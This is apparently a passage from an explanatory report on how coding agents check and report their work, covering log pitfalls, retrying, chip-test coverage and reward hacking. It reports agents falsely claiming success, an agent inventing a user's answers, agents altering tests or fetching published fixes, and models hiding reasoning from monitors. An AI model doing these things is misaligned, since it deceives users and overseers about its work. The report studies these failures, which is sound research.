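*PCBSchemaGen* (Zou, Han and colleagues, 2026) does report error rates. In this system, a language model first extracts rules from each chip's datasheet, including the role of every pin. A model then writes a program that describes the circuit's components and connections. An ordinary program, with no language model in it, checks the result against five layers of rules. One layer checks that power and ground are separate, and another checks that connected pins have compatible roles. Others look for supporting parts that a chip needs, such as capacitors, and compare standard sub-circuits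 with known patterns. The model can use the checker's list of errors to revise its design up to three times.

With this system, GPT-5.4 produced a design that the checker accepted in 94.0% of attempts at 62 tasks written by the researchers, and in 79.3% of attempts at 165 tasks drawn from open-source schematics. To test the checker, senior engineers judged 150 designs it had accepted and 150 it had rejected, without knowing its verdicts. They found 6.7% of the accepted designs faulty and 2.7% of the rejected ones correct. Subtracting the false passes lowers GPT-5.4's 94.0% to 87.3%.

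In the engineers' sample, about 93% of the designs that passed this checker were right, compared with 3% of those that failed. A pass therefore means far more here than in *FeatureArc*, where the agents' own tests barely separated right code from wrong. The tasks are very different, but this checker probably did better partly because its rules came from the chip manufacturers' documents rather than the agent's own understanding of the task. The engineers judged designs rather than finished boards, so they could have missed faults that appear only when the circuit runs.

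Without the layers beyond the basic electrical rules, the checker would have accepted another 10 to 13 percentage points of the designs. When Zou and colleagues made its error messages less detailed, telling the open model Gemma 4 31B only the category of an error and not which pin was at fault, the model's pass rate fell from 81.3% to 60.4%.

Pictures of 3D parts have the same weakness as pictures of circuits. Suppose an agent designs a metal block with computer-aided design (CAD) software and checks it using rendered images. If the block has a sealed cavity by mistake, no outside view will show it. Small errors in size don't show either. If the block is 200 millimetres long and fills an image 1,280 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 0.16 millimetres, so a hole that is 0.1 millimetres too narrow for its bolt looks right. The agent could find both errors by using the CAD software to measure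 the block's volume and the hole's diameter.

### When a picture is the better check

Faults in appearance are usually easier to see in a picture than in the code. A browser positions each element according to many style rules, the font and the length of the text. Two rules that each look reasonable in the code can together place a paragraph on top of a button, and a screenshot makes the overlap obvious.

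Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6*, makes the broader argument that a check catches more errors the more its form differs from that of the work. An agent that rereads its code can easily repeat the assumption that led to the mistake, while a screenshot shows what the code produced. He offers no measurements of screenshot checks. His claim that an agent looking at a screenshot can't make the same mistake twice goes too far, because an agent that has misunderstood the request will approve a page built on the same misunderstanding. Meiklejohn himself recommends a separate check before delivery.

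Anthropic has some practical evidence that looking at the page helps. While building the copy of claude.ai, Claude sometimes ran tests on the code and sent requests to the server without noticing that a feature failed for a user in the browser. It did much better once it had browser tools, because it found bugs that were not obvious from the code. But it also used the tools to click and type, so it's hard to know how much of the improvement came from the images.

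A screenshot that looks wrong is good evidence of a fault, which could be of almost any kind. Even a crashed server may show up as a blank page or an error message. But if the page looks right, the screenshot is good evidence only about appearance, and only if the agent has the intended design to compare it with. An agent can learn more from a screenshot by choosing when to take it. With the address form from the first section, it could press the button, reopen the page in a fresh browser session and then take the screenshot. If the page reads the address from the database, the new address will appear only if the server has stored it.

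## What goes wrong when agents read logs and report results?

Coding agents get much of their evidence as text. A command prints a log of what it did, the harness passes the log to the model, and the model later writes a report for the user. The log may be misleading about the work, and the agent may report it accurately. Or the agent may claim something that the log contradicts or doesn't support. Comparing the report with the log can reveal the second problem but not the first.

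### How a failing test produces a success code

When a command finishes, it returns a number called an exit code. Zero means success and any other number means failure. Scripts and harnesses often use this number instead of the command's printed output to decide what to do next.

Suppose an agent is testing the address form from the first section. To save space in its context window, it keeps only the last line of the output:

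```
$ pytest -q tests/test_address.py | tail -n 1
1 failed, 46 passed in 2.31s
$ echo $?
0
```

Here pytest, a common program for running Python tests, finds a failing test and returns exit code 1. The vertical bar sends pytest's output to `tail`, which prints the last line and returns 0 because it ran without error. The shell normally gives the whole pipeline the exit code of its last command, so `echo $?`, which prints the latest exit code, shows 0.

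A script that checks only the exit code will miss the failure, though an agent that reads the text can still see it. If the agent had added `&& git commit -a` to the first line, the shell would have committed the broken code. The setting `set -o pipefail` prevents this by making the pipeline fail if any command in it fails.

Cutting the output can remove the evidence from the text as well. Suppose the agent runs the server tests and then the page tests as one group, and keeps only the last line of the combined output. It then sees only the page tests' summary. The group returns the exit code of its last command, so a failure in the server tests appears in neither the text nor the exit code, even with `pipefail` on.

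Similarly, when an agent runs tests in the background, the shell returns 0 as soon as it starts the job, before any test has finished. The results go to a file or a later message, and an agent that never reads them knows only that the tests started.

### Test runs that run no tests

A test command can also succeed without testing anything. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studies this in pyflow, a program for analysing code. Its instruction file for coding agents gave `pytest tests/ifds` as the command for one group of tests. In July 2026 the developers moved those tests to another folder but left the old command in place through two later edits of the file.

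The researchers planted small bugs in pyflow and asked two models to fix them. In 78 of 80 runs, the agents used an outdated pytest command that pointed to a folder that no longer existed. Pytest ran no tests, but the call still returned success because the agents had piped the output through `tail`. In 19 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs, the first check of the fix ran no tests.

The agents nearly always recovered, because the text still showed that no tests had run. They fixed the bug in almost every run, and the outdated line led Sonnet to make only about two extra tool calls. But no agent corrected the instruction file, so later sessions would run into the same problem. Mehtiyev and colleagues cite a survey that found possibly outdated references to code in the instruction files of 23.0% of 356 projects.

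An agent has less chance of recovering when the text is wrong too. In *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, Gao (2026) examined a helper script that runs a project's tests through npm. When Gao ran it without npm, the script could finish by printing that all tests were clean, although none had started. Gao also reproduced a known bug in Catch2, a framework for testing C++ programs. A test program that hit an unexpected error returned 1, as it should, but returned 0 when the user asked for a more detailed log.

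### Logs of something other than the finished work

Even a complete and accurate log misleads if the work has changed since it was recorded. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) tests this with agents that configure computer networks. After three tasks had succeeded, the researchers caused a fault in the network and resubmitted the old evidence, three times per task. A judge that considered only the content of the evidence accepted it all nine times. It also accepted all 18 submissions in which the evidence came from the wrong router or contained a substituted record.

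Fixed rules that checked where and when the evidence originated rejected all 27, and adding a language model as another verifier made no difference. Reading the old records more closely wouldn't have helped, because they were accurate when the agent collected them. The remedy is to tie the evidence to the delivered version. *PCM* (2026), for example, proposes running the tests on a named version in a fresh directory that the agent can't change.

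Even a log from the right version of the code may reflect the machine that ran the tests more than the code itself. Jarmak cites a study of automated builds in 1,960 Java projects. Developers reran 3.2% of builds without changing the code, and 67.73% of the rerun builds had a different outcome. Developers tend to rerun builds they already distrust, so the rate for all builds is probably much lower.

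### Reporting a fact and judging what it covers

Even if the tests ran on the right version and the log is complete, the agent still has to work out what the result covers. For the address form, the log might show that a test submitted one address and found it in the database. The agent can conclude from this that the test passed, but not that the form works for every address.

Gao measured these steps separately. In one experiment, two models received saved records of 16 software checks. Some records were complete and some had parts missing, and the models saw the original bug report in half the cases. Gao scored each of the 128 responses on whether it stated the facts correctly, gave the right verdict on the check, and claimed no more than the record supported.

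Of the 128 responses, 122 gave a verdict, and every verdict was correct, so an overseer who scored only the verdicts would have found no errors. But 16 of those 122 responses misreported facts and another 11 claimed too much, which left 95 that were right in all respects.

Models can also reach the wrong verdict after reporting the facts correctly. In an experiment with 25 checks from 13 tasks, Qwen3 reported the facts correctly in 40 of 50 responses under one condition, but gave the right verdict in 32 of those 40. In the other eight, it declined to decide even though it had the facts it needed.

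Gao then studied 118 attempts at 31 bug-fixing tasks by two small open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Devstral Small 2. In 33 attempts, the agent claimed a fix and both tests named in the task passed on the final code. Two bugs in Django, a framework for building websites, show the difference between a false report and an accurate report of a misleading result.

To fix one bug, a Devstral agent edited a function that the test program also used during start-up. The edit referred to something the agent had forgotten to import, so the test program crashed before it reached either of the required test suites. The agent still reported a fix, which was a false report because no test had reached the code in question. When Gao restored the original function only for start-up, the tests ran and failed.

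In the other bug, calling flush on a certain Django output object had no effect. Programs often hold text in memory before sending it on, and a flush sends it immediately. Qwen3-Coder changed the code to flush after every write, but the flush call itself was still broken. The official test wrote some text, called flush, wrote more text, and then checked whether any flush had taken place. The writes had triggered one, so the test passed and the agent reported a fix.

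Gao repeated the test but cleared the record of earlier flushes just before the flush call, and the Qwen agent's patch failed. The patch also crashed on outputs that can't flush, which had worked before the change. Devstral's agents had fixed the same bug properly, and their patch also passed the official test. The Qwen agent reported the test result accurately, so more honesty would not have helped. It needed a test that Devstral's patch would pass and its own would fail.

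Gao selected tasks that could reveal such mechanisms, so these cases don't show how common the mechanisms are. Ordinary tests would have caught some of these cases. In the last 12 attempts, four agents claimed a fix after passing both named tests, but all 12 results failed the projects' wider tests.

### Claims of success and admissions of failure

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) audited the final reports agents wrote after much larger jobs. Five models, all running in Codex, had to build new AI agents, such as one that translates scientific papers, or improve existing ones. The researchers compared each model's final report with the log of its actions, the files it delivered and the feedback it received on a few example cases. They called a report unsupported only if these records contradicted it, so failing the hidden cases afterwards did not count.

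| | New agents | Improved agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports claiming completion | 23 | 17 | 40 |
| Contradicted by the records | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Reports admitting partial completion or failure | 19 | 2 | 21 |
| Contradicted by the records | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All nine unsupported reports claimed completion. If the contradictions had fallen at random among the 61 reports, the chance of this would have been about 1.6%. A user therefore has good reason to take an admission of failure seriously and to check a claim of success. The evidence for trusting admissions is limited, though. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure was contradicted, but with so few reports, the true rate of contradictions could still be as high as about 14%. An agent that admits failure also tends to make fewer claims that its records could contradict.

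In four of the nine reports, the agent said its code worked although it had never run the final version. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its finished program produced the required output in both example cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. In other cases, the agent contradicted evidence it had just received. Qwen3.6 said that its research agent was complete and that every citation led to its source, one round after a judge had scored both example cases 5 out of 100 and found no matching citations.

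The 31 completion claims that the records didn't contradict are weak evidence of the quality of the work. The newly built agents averaged 11.2 out of 100 on the hidden cases. In eleven of those runs, the agent scored at least 90 on the examples it could see, but these runs averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. An agent could therefore have accurately reported a score of 90 and still have delivered something that hardly worked.

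In another set of tasks, the models added features to existing products, which then had to report on their own work. In 13 of the 33 runs that produced something, the product reported outcomes that its logs or data contradicted. One product reported that it had applied a change to the user's files exactly once, but it had never applied the change to the local files.

A much smaller experiment suggests that agents admit failure mainly when it is obvious. A developer gave two models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, four simple tasks in a web browser, with 20 runs per model and task. After each run, a program checked the page against a condition fixed in advance. The agents failed but reported success in 91 of the 160 runs, and they never reported a failure. But when the developer ended the login session halfway through a task, Mistral Small noticed the login page and reported the problem in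 18 of 20 runs.

These results are only suggestive. Both models completed the login task every time but failed 77 of 80 runs on two other tasks, so a quirk in those two tasks or their success conditions could explain most of the total. The developer also built the test program alone and found five measurement errors in it.

### Why severe false reports can be rare when wrong work is common

The evidence so far comes from tasks that researchers set up, but another group examined 8,600 real coding sessions, some from their own work and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of open-source developers' sessions. They looked for overselling, where an agent's messages make the work seem more complete or better checked than the transcript supports. Claude Opus 5 compared the agent's claims in each transcript with the commands the agent ran and the results it received. GPT-5.6 Sol then argued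 against every verdict of severe overselling and could overturn it.

The researchers found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions. They counted a case as severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. In one session, the tool for asking the user questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented all 16 answers, recorded them in a planning file as the user's decisions, and saved the file to the project.

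The figure looks tiny beside the results from *FeatureArc*, where 47.3% of the stages that ended on a passing self-test failed the hidden tests.

Part of the gap comes from what each study counts. The 1.8% leaves out milder overselling, and it is a share of all sessions, including those where the agent had little to report. The agents also did different work in the two studies, but the rates could be far apart even on identical work, because one measures false reports identified by a transcript judge and the other measures wrong code caught by hidden tests.

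The first section described an agent whose code and test both rest on the same misreading of the request. If that agent reports that its test passed, every claim matches the log, so the judge finds no overselling. The transcript, too, is only a partial view of the work. The judge's instructions also excluded errors that the agent had no way to notice. That makes sense in a study of honesty, but it leaves out many of the false passes that benchmarks count.

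The 1.8% figure may also leave out some severe false reports. The researchers designed the judge to avoid false accusations, and they found omissions hard to detect, such as when an agent called its work ready without mentioning that it had skipped a required review. The sessions were not a random sample, so the rate elsewhere could be higher or lower.

Blatant false reports were also uncommon in other measurements, though the rate varied with the task. *VISTA* found that agents claimed a pass after a failed check in 8.3% of its runs. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes small repositories that each offer a proper solution and a shortcut that only looks finished. Over 12 runs each, most of the 14 agents tested never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut, but Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice.

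## What happens when an agent retries or is trained until a check passes?

When a check fails, an agent usually tries again, and some systems generate attempts until one passes. Developers also train models by rewarding attempts that pass. Both practices produce more passes, but many of the passing attempts can still be wrong.

### Retrying on easy and hard tasks

Suppose a check passes all correct work and 10% of wrong work, and let p be the chance that a single attempt is correct. The chance that an attempt passes is then

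s = p + 0.1 × (1 − p),

and by Bayes' rule the chance that a passing attempt is correct is p/s. If 20% of attempts are correct, s is 28% and 71% of accepted work is correct. If only 1% of attempts are correct, s is 10.9% and just 9% of accepted work is correct.

Now let the agent make up to n independent attempts and submit the first one that passes. The chance that it submits anything is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, which grows with every extra attempt. The share of submissions that are correct stays at p/s, because on a given task a pass on the tenth attempt is worth as much as a pass on the first. The chance of submitting correct work is the product of the two:

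(p/s) × [1 − (1 − s)ⁿ].

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves a more general version that also covers checks that sometimes reject correct work. For the two tasks above, the formula gives:

| Share of attempts that are correct | Attempts allowed | Submits correct work | Submits wrong work | Submits nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 20.0% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| 20% | 10 | 68.8% | 27.5% | 3.7% |
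| 1% | 1 | 1.0% | 9.9% | 89.1% |
| 1% | 10 | 6.3% | 62.2% | 31.5% |

The user usually learns that the agent failed if it gets one attempt at the hard task, but usually receives wrong work that has passed a check if it gets ten.

Retrying lowers the share of accepted work that is correct when a batch mixes easy and hard tasks. For example, in a batch of 50 easy and 50 hard tasks, 54% of the accepted work would be correct after one attempt at each task. After up to ten attempts, the share would fall to 46%, because more of the accepted work would come from the hard tasks. A developer who measured the check's reliability on first attempts would therefore overestimate its reliability on later attempts.

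Real attempts are not independent, because a model that misreads a request once will often misread it again. In an example from Iyengar, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solved math problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one correct answer 96% of the time. The measured success rates for each problem imply only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

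An agent that reads the error message before trying again isn't making independent attempts either. The message may help it fix the fault, which raises p, or fit wrong code to the test, which raises the share of wrong work that passes. The gains Hamdi and colleagues measured show that the first effect can be large.

### Experiments with imperfect tests

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested whether weak models could match strong ones by retrying. They used two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, which other researchers had extended with many more tests. They accepted solutions that passed the original tests, then used the extended tests to check which of those solutions were correct.

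Code from weaker models that passed the original tests was wrong more often. For some models, code that passed was correct less often than GPT-4o's unchecked first attempts. Such a model can't match the accuracy of those first attempts by retrying until the tests pass, no matter how many attempts it gets. The models are now old, but the argument depends only on these two rates. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests, so better tests would have removed much of it.

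The researchers also counted the harm from wrong submissions. If a wrong submission does as much harm as a correct one does good, nobody should attempt the hard task in the table, because each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a correct submission and a 9.9% chance of producing a wrong one. In the experiments, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even ignoring computing time. For some weak models, it was zero once a wrong submission did more harm than a correct one did good.

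Iyengar later found that tests are more likely to accept wrong code when a stronger model wrote it. This is compatible with the 2024 result, which concerned the share of passing code that is wrong, because stronger models also make fewer mistakes. Suppose a strong model is right 80% of the time and 30% of its wrong code passes, while a weak model is right 10% of the time and 10% of its wrong code passes. If all correct code passes, 7% of the strong model's passing code is wrong, compared with 47% of the weak model's.

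False passes can have a side benefit when many tasks share one budget. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) examined a method that keeps trying each question until an answer passes. At intermediate budgets, false passes raised the number of questions the method answered correctly, because it used fewer attempts on hard questions, which it still got wrong, and had more left for the others.

Retrying can also do harm when the check rejects correct work. Suppose a check flags N answers and a share π of them are wrong. A retry repairs a share R of the wrong ones and breaks a share D of the correct ones. The number of correct answers then changes by

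N × [πR − (1 − π)D].

In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), replacing every flagged answer with a second attempt gained only 8 correct answers across 1,319 questions, which could easily have been chance.

### How training changes the attempts

Retrying doesn't change the model, so 10% of its wrong attempts at the tasks in the table will pass no matter how often it retries. Training can change that percentage. In one simple method, developers train the model to produce more attempts like the ones that passed. If the model learned to reproduce those attempts exactly, its work would be correct 71% of the time instead of 20% on the easy task, and 9% instead of 1% on the hard task. But all of its remaining wrong work would pass too, so the check would no longer help distinguish correct work from wrong work. Real training pushes in this direction but doesn't go this far, and it can also teach skills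 that help on other tasks. A check that developers kept out of training could still catch some of the errors.

Reinforcement learning, the usual method for training coding agents, lets a model try tasks and makes behaviour that earns a high reward more likely. A common task starts with a bug that developers have already fixed in a public project. The agent gets the older code and a description of the bug, and it earns the reward if its code passes tests that the developers' fix also passes. As *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains, training reinforces anything that passes these tests, whether or not it fixes the bug. In what researchers call reward hacking, some agents have altered the tests, written special cases for the test inputs, or found the original fix somewhere in the environment.

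The best-known early example comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots without a programmed score. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trained the robot to do what the model predicted people would prefer. The method worked well on many tasks. One simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 judgments, which a person made in less than an hour.

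A robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned instead to hold its hand in front of an object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's position. It could learn this without knowing anything about cameras or evaluators, because people preferred the clips that looked like a grasp, and training made the movements in those clips more common. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the team solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

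### A theory of feedback from partial views

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, the agent sees the full state but the evaluator sees only observations, such as a log. The evaluator uses these observations to form a belief about what the agent did in each of two runs, estimates how good each run was, and chooses between them. It may choose the run that looks worse, but this becomes less likely as the gap between the two estimates grows.

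The standard training method treats these choices as judgments of what actually happened. With enough comparisons, it therefore finds the policy (the way of acting) with the highest apparent value, J_obs, which can differ from the true value J:

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

E⁺ is the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates the policy's results, and E⁻ is the average amount by which they underestimate them. Suppose training picks a policy that looks better than the best policy but is worse. By the equation, it must have a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻ than the best policy. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation, because the agent's work looks better than it is, and the second overjustification, because the agent gives up real value to avoid being underrated.

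One of their examples shows both. An agent installs a graphics driver, then can either stop or try to install CUDA, which lets programs run calculations on the graphics card. It can also suppress the error message. The agent scores 1 point if it stops after the driver, 11 if CUDA installs successfully, −4 if the installation fails visibly and −5 if it fails with the error hidden.

An agent that hides a failure leaves the same log as one that stops. An evaluator who sees this log assigns probability h to a hidden failure, so they value the run at 1 − 6h. The table gives each policy's true and apparent value in two situations. In the first, CUDA installs half the time and h is 0.5. In the second, it installs 10% of the time and h is 0.9.

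| Policy | True value, first situation | Apparent value, first situation | True value, second situation | Apparent value, second situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try, and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try, and hide any error | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |

In the first situation, training produces a policy that hides errors, although logging them is better. Training would keep producing this policy until the evaluator was more than five-sixths sure that a silent log meant a hidden failure. In the second situation, the evaluator is that suspicious. The agent should stop because the installation will probably fail, but stopping looks like hiding a failure. Training therefore produces a policy that attempts the installation anyway, which will probably fail visibly. Lang and colleagues obtained both results in simulated training.

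They then gave the learning method an exact description of the evaluator's beliefs. It still hid errors in the first situation, because the evaluator's choices were consistent with several sets of values, including some that favoured hiding errors. It chose correctly in the second situation, which the researchers attributed to luck. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) extends this idea by proposing to assign feedback to what the evaluator believed the agent did, rather than to what it actually did.

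The theorem assumes that the same state always produces the same observation, and that evaluators calculate expected values over complete histories of events, which Lang and colleagues acknowledge real people do not do. The evaluator also doesn't know the agent's policy. An ideal evaluator who knew exactly how often the agent hid errors would value silent logs correctly on average, and the gap between J_obs and J would disappear.

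The model also omits the agent's messages, because the observations depend only on the state. Coding agents write the summaries that users read, so they have more ways to create a false impression than the agent in the example.

### Reward hacking in recent models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes an accident of this kind. Anthropic had unintentionally rewarded the model for guessing login credentials in some training environments where it operated a computer. The model then showed related reward hacking in environments that Anthropic had not used for training. Anthropic audited all the computer-use environments and removed the affected ones from future training. Despite the accident, the finished model was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had completed a task.

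*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), which describes another family of models, also reports reward hacking in early experiments. When repairing code, the agents often obtained the published fix from outside the task. That fix may be good code, but rewarding it teaches the model to search for answers rather than repair bugs. The developers had an agent look for exploits in each environment, and it found many that they had not seen during training and that their usual clean-up had missed. They kept fixing environments until the agent found no more exploits, though a more capable agent might still find some.

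*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures how often models cheat by giving them tasks whose tests contradict the specification. Code that follows the specification fails, so an agent that passes must have violated it. Frontier models passed frequently, and stronger models generally passed more often.

That pattern has not held for every newer model. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for the earlier Opus 4.6. When the prompt discouraged cheating, the rates fell to 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. On impossible tasks in a graphical interface, the same kind of prompt reduced Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6 cheated more often with the prompt (31.6%) than without it (24.0%).

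### Telling a mistake from exploitation

The address form discussed earlier shows "Saved" before the database has stored anything. The agent may have assumed that the write would always succeed, or it may have seen the write fail and made the banner appear without waiting for the database so that the page test would pass. The finished code could be identical in both cases, so even a perfect review of it could not show whether the agent knew about the failure when it wrote the code.

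Telling an agent about the missed fault may be enough to correct a mistake, but an agent that is deliberately trying to pass the check may use the same information to pass the next version too.

Before blaming the agent, a reviewer should rule out a faulty test. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in its own test suite, all but one of which the researchers had first blamed on the model. At least 24 made the suite reject correct work, and two let wrong work through. One task was supposed to require a program that solved the equations of fluid flow, but a minimal program without a solver could also pass. The three strongest models had written real solvers anyway, which the researchers learned only by reading the code.

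The order of events in the log is useful evidence of intent. An agent that changed a test after seeing it fail is harder to excuse than one that never ran the test. *Incident-Arena* used GPT-6 Astra to give each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. Scores from 0.3 covered questionable acts such as looking for solution files, most of which had no effect on the result. Scores from 0.85 typically meant the agent planned to pass the checks without making the intended repair, for example by deliberately restoring a service only temporarily. The researchers counted an exploit as successful only if the run also earned the reward. An agent that wrongly believed its temporary repair would last could earn the same reward, so distinguishing an exploit from a mistake depends on how well GPT-6 Astra interprets the log.

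A stricter test can show that work is wrong but not why. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) rewards models for passing a test program with known loopholes and audits their code with a stricter one. The researchers also check whether the models' written reasoning discloses the confirmed hacks.

A plan to fool the test in an agent's reasoning is strong evidence of exploitation, but the absence of such a plan is weaker evidence of innocence. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. In September 2026, the news site Transformer reported that GPT-6 Astra could manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information.

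### Training models to admit it

One response is to reward honesty separately. The reward for an answer usually combines several qualities, such as correctness, completeness, honesty and style (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), so a dishonest answer can still earn a high reward if it looks correct and complete. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a method in which the model produces a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. Training rewards the confession only for honesty. If the model admits that it hacked a test, its reward for the confession goes up and its reward for the answer stays the same.

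In one example, a model had to write sentences with set numbers of words. It put false word counts after its sentences, then admitted in its confession that it had not met the requirement. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* reports that in stress tests the model broke a rule and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those in which the model broke no rule. If it broke a rule in 10% of cases, for example, it would have failed to admit 44% of its violations.

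During training, the model's answers became better at fooling a weak judge, while its confessions became more accurate. This is encouraging because the pressure to produce answers that looked good did not make the confessions less accurate. But a model can confess only to what it knows, so an honest confession would not reveal that the model had misread the request.

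## What does test coverage tell a chip designer, and what does it miss?

Chip designers rely heavily on coverage to decide when they have tested a design enough to manufacture it. Coverage measures which parts of the design, or which situations, the tests have exercised. Low coverage shows where tests are missing. But a design can reach 100% coverage and still contain bugs, even in code that the tests ran many times.

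### How engineers test a chip before it exists

Engineers design digital chips by writing code called a register-transfer level (RTL) description. It describes the chip's registers, which are small stores of data that update on the tick of a clock, and the logic that calculates their next values. Software turns this code into logic gates and then into a layout for the factory. Once the factory has made the chip, fixing a fault in the logic usually means making a new version.

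Before manufacturing a chip, engineers run its RTL in a simulator, a program that works out the value of every register at every tick. Another program, the testbench, feeds inputs to the simulated chip and checks the outputs. It often includes a reference model, which serves as the oracle by calculating what the outputs should be, and a scoreboard, which compares the chip's outputs with the model's.

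*SoK* (Murali, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) describes the reference models that engineers use for processors. These models track everything visible to a program running on the processor, but leave out the low-level details of how the processor works. A fault in those details therefore causes a mismatch with the model only if it changes something visible to a program.

Testbenches can be larger than the designs they test. One memory controller at the chipmaker Analog Devices had about 18,000 lines of RTL and a testbench of about 42,000 lines, according to Brownell's *Who's Watching the Watchmen?*. *Agentic AI-based Coverage Closure for Formal Verification* (Pothireddypalli, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that testing designs and proving them correct takes up to 60% of a chip project's time.

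Even so, engineers can't try every input. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ × 2⁶⁴ = 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, about four billion times as many as the averaging function in the first section. Most circuits also have memory, so their output depends on earlier inputs too.

### What coverage counts

Code coverage measures how much of the RTL has run during testing. Suppose a register takes one value if two signals are both on and another value otherwise. If both signals are on in every test, only one of the two assignments runs, and line coverage is 50%. Other kinds of code coverage record whether each signal has switched between 0 and 1, or whether each condition has been both true and false. Software collects all these measurements automatically.

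Functional coverage measures how many situations on a list have occurred. Engineers write the list from the specification, and it might include a write to a full memory or two requests in the same cycle. If they leave a situation off the list, functional coverage doesn't measure whether it has occurred.

Engineers usually generate inputs at random within constraints, such as requiring every address to lie inside the memory, to reach many situations without writing a test for each. They then work towards a coverage target, a process they call coverage closure. Progress slows because random tests increasingly repeat what earlier tests did. Texas A&M University's *Accelerating Functional Verification with Machine Learning* (2025) reports that, for a cache (a fast memory) serving four processor cores, random inputs took 50,000 clock cycles to reach 80% of one coverage measure and another 65,000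 to reach the remaining 20%.

Random testing slows down as it nears full coverage, even when every situation is equally likely. If each test reaches one of 12 equally likely situations, it takes 15 tests on average to reach the first nine and another 22 to reach the last three. In a real design, the last few situations are often much less likely than the others. Engineers either write tests for them by hand, which often takes more than half of the total verification time, or use machine learning to choose the tests. For one group of 827 situations in the cache, machine learning cut the number of tests needed for full coverage from 587 to 129.

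### A queue with two bugs

A small example shows what these measures can miss. Take a queue that holds up to 16 items and releases them in the order they arrived. In each clock cycle, the rest of the chip can do nothing, write an item, read an item, or do both at once. The queue can be empty, partly full or full. Four operations and three fill levels make 12 combinations, and the tests have tried 11 of them:

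| | Nothing | Write | Read | Write and read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Tried | Tried | Tried | Tried |
| Partly full | Tried | Tried | Tried | Tried |
| Full | Tried | Tried | Tried | Never tried |

The specification requires a full queue to accept a new item if a read frees a place in the same cycle. The RTL decides what to accept in two lines:

```
accept_write = write && !full;
accept_read  = read  && !empty;
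```

The first line is wrong, because it rejects every write to a full queue. It should be `write && (!full || read)`. The existing tests have run both lines with the queue full, empty and in between, so code coverage is 100%. Code coverage measures only the code that exists, so it can't reveal a missing condition. Functional coverage does better here, because a score of 11 out of 12 leads directly to the missing test.

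An engineer adds a test that fills the queue, reads and writes in the same cycle, and stops. This brings functional coverage to 12 out of 12, and the test passes even though the queue has lost the new item. The scoreboard compares only the items that come out, and the read correctly returned the oldest one. The new item should have gone to the back of the queue, so the test would have found the bug only if it had kept reading past the other 15 items.

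The queue has another bug, in a combination that the tests included from the start. When a write arrives at a full queue and nothing is being read, the queue must reject the item and raise an overflow flag to alert the sender. The flag comes on one cycle late, after the sender has deleted its copy. The tests triggered this fault and its effect reached an output, but the scoreboard doesn't check the flag. Every item that comes out is correct, so more tests of this kind would also pass.

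As described in the first section, a test reveals a fault only if it triggers the fault, carries its effect to a point that the testbench observes, and compares the value there with the correct one. Brownell calls these steps activation, propagation and detection. Coverage mainly measures activation, and does so incompletely, because it records that a line ran or a situation occurred, which may not be enough to trigger a fault that depends on particular data.

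### Missing comparisons in real testbenches

Brownell's team at Analog Devices chose to examine a part of a signal processor that it had tested as thoroughly as it could. Code and functional coverage were both 100%, and the tests had passed for several weeks, but the team found a missing comparison. One output pin had its own test and checker, but an engineer had copied the code to switch on the checker from elsewhere without adapting it, so the checker never ran. The repaired checker found no bug in the design, but the old one would have missed one.

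The company's other testbenches had similar gaps. Nearly every one had some output pins that engineers believed they were checking but weren't. The pins switched on and off during the tests, so coverage counted them. Engineers also tended to check that something happened when it should, but not that it didn't happen at other times. A clock that was supposed to run only on request could have run all the time without failing a test.

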